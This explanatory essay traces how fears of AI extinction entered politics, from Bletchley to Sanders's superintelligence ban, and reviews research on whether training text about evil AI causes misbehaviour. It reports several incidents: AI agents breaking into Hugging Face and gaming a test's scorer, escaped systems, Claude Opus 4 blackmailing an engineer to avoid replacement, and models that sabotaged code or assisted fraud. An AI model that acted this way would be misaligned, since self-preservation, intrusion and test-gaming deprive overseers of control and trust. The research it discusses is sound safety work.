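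According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed in November 2026 that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. Neither government put this in a written statement. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. They might then give orders without making the decisions themselves.

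### From an expert's sentence to a summit

At a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal read Sam Altman a line that Altman had once written, which called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have had in mind the effect on jobs, a harm that legislators already knew how to discuss.

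The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, took the warning more literally. Eight days after that hearing, he met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Downing Street's account listed "existential threats" among the risks discussed. In a speech that October, Sunak quoted the one-sentence statement on extinction, said people did not need to lose sleep over it, and announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models. The timing is fairly strong evidence that experts influenced him directly. The warning also suited his aim of giving Britain a leading role in the technology.

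Ursula von der Leyen had quoted the same sentence to the European Parliament on 13 September. She then proposed an international panel on AI, like the one that assesses climate science, and offered European start-ups the use of public supercomputers to train their models. The panel was a plausible response to a risk of extinction, but the supercomputers would, if anything, speed up development of the technology she had just warned about.

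Price remarked that the question of extinction had come up in some surprising places that year, including the White House and Downing Street. In November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on AI at Bletchley Park. The declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and mentioned problems in controlling AI, but did not use the word "extinction". It mainly committed the signatories to further meetings and shared research.

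Kamala Harris, then the American vice president, gave a speech in London on the first day of the summit and argued that a wider range of harms deserved its attention. She asked whether it isn't existential for an old man to lose his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm, though such a loss falls outside the usual definition of "existential".

### "Science-fiction risks" in California

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down completely, pay for yearly audits and report safety incidents. The state could have sued over "critical harms", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from an attack on infrastructure.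 The definition also included comparable harm caused by a model acting with little human oversight.

The computer scientist Andrew Ng told the *Financial Times* that the bill created huge liabilities for "science-fiction risks". The phrase lets critics make a proposal sound childish without arguing that the danger is impossible. It also didn't describe the whole bill, which dealt partly with hackers and people who want biological weapons, and such people already exist. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from Silicon Valley, raised a version of the distraction objection in a letter to Wiener, writing that the bill concentrated on hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored demonstrable ones, such as discrimination and deepfakes.

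People who make science fiction took the other side. More than 125 actors, directors and others from the entertainment industry signed a letter asking Governor Gavin Newsom to approve the bill. They included J. J. Abrams and Mark Hamill, who have both worked on *Star Wars* films.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. He wrote that the state could not afford to wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he did not call the danger science fiction. He objected that the bill regulated models by their size rather than by how people used them, so it would miss smaller models that were just as dangerous. He also noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California, which suggests that their opposition mattered. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. It requires large developers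 to publish their safety plans and report certain incidents, including a loss of control that injures someone.

### Paris and a change of name

Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. In February his vice president, JD Vance, said at a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety, and that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future.

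Three days later, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government dropped work on present harms, saying that the institute would not cover bias or freedom of speech and would concentrate on dangers such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and crime. The institute kept studying whether people could lose control of AI, so the change was not the retreat from the fear of extinction that it looks like.

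In May 2025 Vance told Ross Douthat of *The New York Times* that he had read *AI 2027*. When Douthat asked whether the United States might pause, Vance said he didn't know, because China might carry on and Americans could then end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." In *AI 2027*, the race with China is one reason people lose control of AI. Vance feared subjugation by a rival country, whether he took that fear from *AI 2027* or already had it.

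### Sanders, Bannon and the agents' messages

Senator Bernie Sanders was slower to talk about extinction. In late 2025 he held a public event with Geoffrey Hinton. But a Senate speech he gave that December, reported in Common Dreams' *‘Who Will Be in Charge?’*, was mostly about billionaires controlling AI and the nearly 100 million American jobs it might replace.

Sanders's next proposal, in March, was a draft *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) that people could support whether they feared extinction or higher electricity bills. Its first finding is that experts and industry leaders have warned of "catastrophic consequences" from unchecked AI. The bill would stop the construction of data centres until Congress passed laws to protect the public.

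On 3 September 2026 Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls him the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. He introduced the bill with a story, quoting online a conversation between the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face, according to NDTV's *Bernie Sanders' New Bill Can Send OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs To Jail* (2026). In one message an agent said it had found other agents, and another message read "We should obey collective."

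The messages were real, and they sound like the start of a robot uprising. But Wijk and colleagues had found that most of the agents were trying to learn how a test would score them. Sanders turned the incident into a familiar story by choosing which lines to quote, without inventing any.

On 15 September Bernie Sanders appeared at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington with Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser. The Future of Life Institute organised the event, and nearly 300 people attended. WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) reports that the two men agreed on little besides their distrust of the industry. Sanders hoped that Trump and Xi would negotiate a treaty to pause advanced AI. Bannon told the audience, "We're not doomers." He wanted to remove all Chinese nationals from American laboratories and restrict any exchange of chips or knowledge with China.

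The coalition can draw a crowd, but it will struggle to write a law because its members object to AI for different reasons. It gained at least one more supporter the next day, when Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause (Stan, 2026, *Hit the brakes*).

### Trump's accord and the talks with China

Trump did not want new rules, and in mid-September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. On 29 September he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the accord's measures, such as internal and external safety audits, as largely voluntary. The accord leaves room for later regulation, and Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself.

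The accord's name is misleading. Trump dislikes the term "AI" and replaced it with "super intelligence", or SI, so the accord covers the AI that companies already sell. Sanders's bill uses "superintelligence" to mean machines that surpass people. When Trump says he opposes anything that would stifle superintelligence, he is defending the whole AI industry, though it sounds as if he is defending what Sanders wants to ban.

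The same change of words affected diplomacy. On 25 September, after Xi visited Washington, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for the two governments to communicate about incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, and the Chinese text uses "AI" wherever the American text uses "SI".

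The channel resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis. It is meant to stop one country from mistaking an accident for an attack. If runaway American AI agents got into a Chinese power company's computers, Beijing would need to know quickly that nobody had sent them. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked how the two sides would define an incident and who would staff each end of the channel. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, thought an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

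### What the measures would do

Politicians who talk about extinction don't always propose anything that would prevent it. The table compares Biden's order with two of the bills Congress has considered in 2026.

| Measure | Provisions on catastrophe or loss of control | Other provisions | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order (October 2023) | Developers had to report safety tests of the largest models. The models of concern included any that could evade human control by deception. | Discrimination, privacy, workers, consumer protection, labels on AI-made material | Revoked in January 2025 |
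| FRONTIER Act (June 2026) | Independent audits, incident reports and continuing safety assessments. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. | Reports of cybersecurity incidents; limits on what states may require | In the House, where one of its two authors is rewriting it |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (September 2026) | A permanent ban, a pause on advanced AI until a new federal department has set rules, removal of dangerous capabilities, and international agreements | Little, apart from what the new department's safety rules might cover | Introduced, with poor prospects |

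Biden spoke of many harms, and his order was similarly broad. Sanders called AI "an existential threat to humanity", and his bill is almost entirely about that threat. The comparison with nuclear war also appears in the bill's penalties. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*, people who broke the ban could get up to 20 years in prison, similar to the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026), means they would be forced to dissolve.

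The hardest part of such a law is defining what it bans. The Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reprints the senator's announcement, which defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity. MeriTalk quotes a summary that sets a much lower threshold, requiring only that AI match human performance across a broad range of tasks.

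The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), lists other criteria, including the ability to get into secured systems without permission and to keep running when a person tries to shut the system down. The announcement treats such abilities separately, as dangerous capabilities that the new department would have companies remove. If Crowell & Moring are right, the ban could cover models that companies have now, because the agents at Hugging Face had already got into secured systems.

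The FRONTIER Act uses calmer language and would probably do more about existing AI. It also shows why people who want AI safety can disagree about a safety bill. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) explains that the bill's original text would bar states from setting their own requirements for developers on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure, although states could still protect minors. Lori Trahan, the Democrat who wrote the bill with the Republican Jay Obernolte, is changing this so that stricter state laws survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that she would also add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

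A draft Senate bill raises the same difficulty. It would let the federal government block unsafe models but override state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representative Ted Lieu plans to push in the new Congress, is the proposal closest to a film plot. HAL and Skynet both turn on people who try to switch them off. The bill would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems, and the homeland security secretary could order them to do so after certain catastrophic incidents. A switch would have been useful against the Hugging Face agents, which people managed to stop. But if a system could copy itself elsewhere or disable the switch, a shutdown order would come too late.

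### What moved the politicians

Public fear of extinction does not explain the timing of these events very well. In YouGov's polls, it was about as common in April 2026, before most of the bills, as in November 2023, the month of the Bletchley summit. It dipped in late 2024, shortly before governments lost interest, but Trump's election is a simpler explanation for the change in Washington.

Public opinion has had a clearer effect on policy about data centres. On 9 November 2026, six days after the midterm elections, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that includes protections for electricity customers. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, says opposition to data centres helped shape key races as Democrats won control of Congress. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports an exit poll in which two-thirds of voters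 expected AI to do society more harm than good, though that isn't the same as a mandate to prevent extinction.

Some winning candidates did mention the dangers of advanced AI. In his victory speech, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia said that "tech titans build bunkers" while they warn that their AI risks human extinction. He was using their warning to attack their wealth and selfishness. Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in Michigan, had called for a ban on superintelligence. His victory shows that a candidate can hold this position and win, but it doesn't show that the position won him votes.

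Security incidents fit the timing of the autumn's proposals better. Sanders's office cited the escapes of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta systems as reasons for the ban. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that ten House members from both parties cited escaped agents when they asked their leaders to speed up AI bills. These are only the stated reasons, and politicians often cite the latest news to support what they already wanted. Incidents also can't explain everything, because Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in June, before the break-in at Hugging Face. Also in June, Trump ordered a voluntary process for companies to share new models with the government before release.

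Insiders issued warnings before both periods of intense activity, in 2023 and September 2026. Legislators still respond to them directly. When Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that humanity might lose control of superintelligence, Representative Yassamin Ansari shared his essay and called for a pause and a ban. Several employees of AI companies endorsed Sanders's bill by name, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). But insiders gave such warnings throughout 2024 and 2025 too, when governments were moving the other way. In 2026 they could point to an actual escape, so the warnings and the incidents probably reinforced each other.

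Campaigners have tried to turn this attention into votes. In early December, a group called Irreplaceable launched a seven-figure campaign, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, to halt the development of the most advanced AI. Public First, a group that shares its name with the London polling firm, spent more than $63 million on the midterms to elect supporters of stricter rules. People who suspect regulatory capture can point to its donors, who include Dario Amodei and Anthropic. Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and whose backers include the investor Marc Andreessen, spent at least $54 million.

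Voters elected 10 of the 17 congressional candidates that Public First backed and 41 of the 48 that Leading the Future backed, though many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats. Spending didn't reliably decide even the close contests. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, lost a House primary although Public First spent $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. Lobbyists have an easier job when they only need to stop a bill. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus in Congress in September, and the Associated Press found none on the core ideas in December.

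The president's opposition may matter more than the lobbyists' money. In February 2026, the White House wrote to Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to an AI safety bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Fiefia later beat a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, so the bill evidently hadn't turned most Republican voters against him.

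In the new Congress, Democrats will have 56 of the 100 senators and at least 259 of the 435 representatives. They will need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. Overriding a Trump veto will take 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes, which means at least 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House.

Opponents of a pause now seem to rely more on rivalry with China than on calling the danger science fiction. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said in September that he supported guardrails but that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China". He can argue this without denying that AI is dangerous, so it is more useful to him after the summer's break-ins than Ng's phrase would have been. Sanders responds by proposing international agreements, and the talks between Trump and Xi show that the two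 countries can at least discuss AI.

Rivalry can also produce regulation. In early December, House leaders of both parties supported adding limits on the sale of advanced chips to China to the annual defence bill. Such limits could slow Chinese work on superintelligence.

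## Whether the stories can bring about what they warn of

American politicians cite a race with China as a reason not to regulate AI. American companies were racing one another earlier, and fear of catastrophe helped start that race. People who thought superintelligence might end humanity founded OpenAI and later Anthropic, partly so that someone careful would build it first. If they sped up AI development, their warnings helped create the danger. A newer worry is that language models, which learn from text that includes decades of stories about treacherous AI, may learn to act like the AI in those stories.

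### Building it before someone worse does

In February 2015 Sam Altman published the line about superhuman machines that Senator Blumenthal later read back to him. That May he emailed Elon Musk that he saw almost no chance of stopping humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. They and several others announced OpenAI in December. The email became public only through Musk's later lawsuit against the company, which makes it better evidence of Altman's thinking than a press announcement, though Altman was also pitching to a rich man who already distrusted Google.

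Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. In the constitution it wrote for its Claude models, Anthropic calls its position a calculated bet that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better for developers who care about safety to be at the front. Musk signed the letter calling for a pause in March 2023 and announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

In February 2023 Altman tweeted that Eliezer Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up the arrival of human-level AI and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. *Examples of self-fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment*, an online forum discussion, links to the tweet as a possible case. Altman may have been teasing a critic, but if he meant it, he was crediting the person best known for warning against superintelligence with helping to bring about the company that released ChatGPT.

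Fearing that AI will cause human extinction is not enough to make someone build it. Yudkowsky has that fear and wants governments to forbid the technology. Altman shared the fear, but he started an AI company because he also believed that nobody could stop the technology from being built.

His reasoning can be sound for one founder and still leave the world worse off. Suppose a founder expects a 20% chance of catastrophe if a careless rival builds superintelligence, and a 10% chance if her own company does. If she joins in and has an even chance of finishing first, the overall risk falls to 15%. But each company will hurry more if it has a competitor. If haste adds more than 5 percentage points to each company's risk, the overall risk rises above the original 20%. Although she knows how careful she means to be, she can only guess how much she will hurry her rival.

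In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished the dangers of talking about an AI race, running one, and somebody winning it. They argued that talk alone can do harm, because people who think they are in a race cut corners on safety and stop cooperating with the other side. They wanted researchers to describe AI as a shared project instead. Their argument is about incentives, and they didn't measure whether the talk changed what any company or government did.

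The atomic bomb is the obvious precedent. Leo Szilard and other refugee physicists urged the United States to study the bomb because they feared that Germany would build one first. By late 1944 American investigators in Europe had found that Germany was nowhere near having one, but the Manhattan Project carried on. Joseph Rotblat left when he learned this, and few if any of his colleagues followed. OpenAI's founders had better grounds for their fear, since Google led the field in 2015, but the bomb project shows that a race can continue after the reason for starting it is gone.

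Companies might have raced to build AI even without the warnings. Neural networks started winning image-recognition contests in 2012, and Google bought the AI company DeepMind in January 2014, months before Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, in 2017. There was plenty of money to be made from AI, whether or not anyone feared extinction. But DeepMind isn't a clear example of AI developing without the warnings, because one of its founders, Shane Legg, had long worried about human extinction.

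The founders' effect on timing is easier to see. Google had chatbots before November 2022 but had not released them widely, and it hurried after ChatGPT appeared. Anthropic says it had trained a first version of Claude in spring 2022 and held it back. Without OpenAI, the public race would probably have started later and with fewer companies, though nobody can say how much later or how many fewer. The founders' fear came more from books, essays and private conversations about superintelligence than from films.

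### Learning to play the villain

A developer first trains a language model to predict enormous amounts of text, a stage called pretraining, and then trains it to behave as a helpful assistant. The model learns from the text how writers usually portray AI. If they usually portray it as lying to its makers, a model writing as an AI may lie too.

Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, publicised the idea that AI models could learn to misbehave from text predicting that they will, in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025). According to Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, he observes that the misbehaviour researchers now see is suspiciously similar to what people had predicted online. The predictions may have been right, researchers may find only what they look for, or models may have learned the behaviour from the predictions.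 Turner called the problem "pretty hypothetical" but thought the mechanism was probably real.

Some small examples support him. Researchers trained a model on sentences saying that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German and that a company called Latent makes Pangolin. When they told the model that it was Latent's AI, it answered in German. Anthropic also found that, during training, Claude 4 sometimes adopted the persona of a deceptive AI from the company's published research. It had probably learned the persona from research transcripts that Anthropic had put online, rather than from fiction.

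Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran what they call the first controlled study. They trained four models that differed only in what they had learned about AI. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), far fewer than leading models have. One model learned from ordinary web text. Another learned from web text with most discussion of AI filtered out, along with hostile machines such as HAL. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus millions of machine-written documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs faced hard choices and behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

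The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering a good action and a bad one. In one question, adapted from *AI 2027*, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. The extra documents covered the situations in the questions drawn from articles but not those in the textbook questions, which tested whether the models applied what they had learned to other situations.

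| What the model learned from | Chose the bad action, article questions | Chose the bad action, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Text about AI clearly affected the answers. But a model that picked at random would choose the bad action half the time, so the 51% looks more like random choice than a preference for the bad action. The extra bad examples also had no effect on the textbook questions. The good examples had a much larger effect, which extended to the textbook questions.

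Tice and colleagues next gave all four models the same further training as assistants, then told them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model with good examples chose the bad action on 9% of the article questions, compared with 34% for the model with ordinary text. The model with extra bad examples also did better than the one with ordinary text, perhaps because later training can more easily correct behaviour that a model already represents clearly. The harm from bad examples outlasted the further training only in versions that got them late in pretraining.

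These results are answers to multiple-choice questions, and the researchers could train each model only once. The documents also mixed film plots and science fiction with news, lectures and research papers. The experiment therefore can't show whether *The Terminator* does more harm than a paper on deceptive AI, or whether it does any harm.

### Anthropic blames the internet

In 2025 Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 by putting it in charge of an invented company's email. The emails revealed that an engineer was about to replace the model and was having an affair. The model often threatened to expose him. Fortune (2025) called the test "fictional and highly contrived", because it left the model little choice except blackmail or replacement. In some versions, Opus 4 chose blackmail up to 96% of the time, and models from other companies behaved similarly.

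On 8 May 2026 Anthropic said it believed the behaviour came from "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic says internet posts about ‘Evil AI’ behind Claude’s blackmail threats*. The company added that its later training had made the behaviour neither worse nor better.

In a more cautious technical account, *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) write that the model "most likely" learned what to expect of AIs from science fiction. They found that Claude behaved worse in a related test when the AI in the scenario had a different name, which suggests that it was falling back on a general idea of an AI. They also trained models on stories they had written about AIs that behave well. A large set of these stories, together with documents about Claude's constitution, cut the blackmail rate from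 65% to 19%.

However, fixing a problem doesn't show what caused it. Kutasov and colleagues report no test in which they removed science fiction from the training text. They also got excellent results with conversations in which a person faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice, which aren't stories about AI. And they say that almost all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of chat, with no practice at using tools on its own. Stories about villainous AI may have shown the model how to misbehave, but gaps in Anthropic's training left it free to do so.

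Futurism's *Anthropic Says Claude Turned Evil for a Bizarre Reason* accused Anthropic of blaming humanity's writing for a fault in its own product. Thubron (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail people from "evil" AI stories online*, reports that Musk joked that it might have been Yudkowsky's fault, then added "Maybe me too". A commenter on Turner's post had expected people to use the idea as a "cheap rhetorical cudgel" against anyone who warns about AI.

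A science fiction writer who commented on the Transformer article rejects this explanation entirely. He thinks machines in fiction resist being switched off because staying on helps with almost any goal, and that a real machine would do the same without being trained on such stories. The 31% in the filtered model is compatible with his view, though a small model may also have picked bad actions because it misunderstood the questions. The break-in at Hugging Face also fits the villain theory poorly, because the agents spent their effort on a test's scorer rather than on the larger aims typical of film villains.

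### Filtering, better examples and new fiction

Developers could remove stories of hostile AI from the training text. According to Transformer, this works only if they catch roughly 90% of the harmful examples. The filter that Tice and colleagues used removed over 9% of the pretraining text and still helped much less than adding good examples did. Many of the good examples show an AI that considers doing wrong and decides against it, which a model trained only on filtered text would not see. The case for removing details of how researchers monitor and test AI is stronger. Alek Westover of Redwood Research argues that a model without those details would have to work out how to get round security measures, and would be more likely to make mistakes that people could catch. A less drastic option is to label the stories as good or bad, so that a model can learn from the bad ones without imitating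 them.

Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit of adding examples of AI behaving well by adding them only in the last tenth of pretraining. The models' average score across seven tests of general ability fell by only 2 to 4 percentage points. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical later training could end up with different values if they had first been trained on different documents about intended behaviour.

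Good examples don't make a model safe. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test. But Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on scenarios very similar to the test, almost never blackmailed anyone either, yet it misbehaved much more than later models in unfamiliar situations. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which leading models from that year sabotaged code and assisted fraud.

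Finn (2026), in *Better Bedtime Stories for AI*, compares the problem to bad parenting because people tell their machines frightening tales and seldom show them a robot behaving well. Novelists can't do much about this, given the amount of text involved. Kutasov and colleagues used about 12,000 machine-written stories in one experiment, and Tice and colleagues generated almost 15 million documents. One organisation received a $5,000 grant to look into an "AI fiction publishing house".

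New fiction might do more for human readers. According to Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, has run a competition for teams that imagine worlds with friendly AI and supports a contest for television scripts. One winning script is set in a town where AI serves everyone equally until a rare murder shakes the residents. Scientific American adds that people who expect a chatbot to manipulate them can draw hostile answers from it, so hopeful stories might improve its answers by changing how people talk to it. The article gives no evidence that any of these stories has had this effect.

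### Which stories are missing, and who should supply them

The 25 scholars interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* in summer 2020, from fields ranging from computing to literature, wanted less spectacular stories about AI. All of them thought polarised stories were unhelpful. In their view, the hopeful stories were too optimistic or made AI sound like magic, while the frightening ones were about extinction or about personal ruin, such as losing a job.

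Participants wanted more stories about ordinary uses of AI. One pointed out that much useful AI is used in factories, farms and postal sorting, where writers and the public spend little time. Another asked who "we" are when people say that "we" want self-driving cars. A participant with very poor eyesight longed for one, but their partner hated the idea. Several suggested writing stories with the people the technology will affect.

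One participant wondered how people would see AI if their first story about it had been *WALL-E*, in which a small robot cleans up after humanity. But even a gentle story can include the old fears. The ship's computer in the film defies its captain, and the passengers have become too pampered to walk.

The study records what experts thought was missing, but it didn't count the stories that exist. Some of the opinions also look less sound now. Almost all the participants thought that superintelligence belonged in fiction, and one called the idea that AI could substitute for people "absolute nonsense". If a campaign in 2020 had tried to replace frightening stories with ones these experts considered realistic, it would have played down dangers that many AI researchers now take seriously.

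The best reason not to manage the public's stories is that nobody knows in advance which warnings will turn out to be right, and a society that discouraged the alarming ones would lose some of its chances to prepare. Discouraging them probably couldn't succeed anyway, because so many of the stories already exist. Turner himself seems to have told a commenter that he didn't think self-censorship would make a difference among the trillions of words in the training text.

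Developers can act without the public's cooperation, because they choose what their models learn from. They can leave stories like *The Terminator* out of the training text, or keep them and add better examples. But this lets a few companies decide what a good AI is like. Anthropic's stories show an AI that follows Anthropic's constitution, and Tice and colleagues warn that someone with bad intentions could use such training to instil other values.
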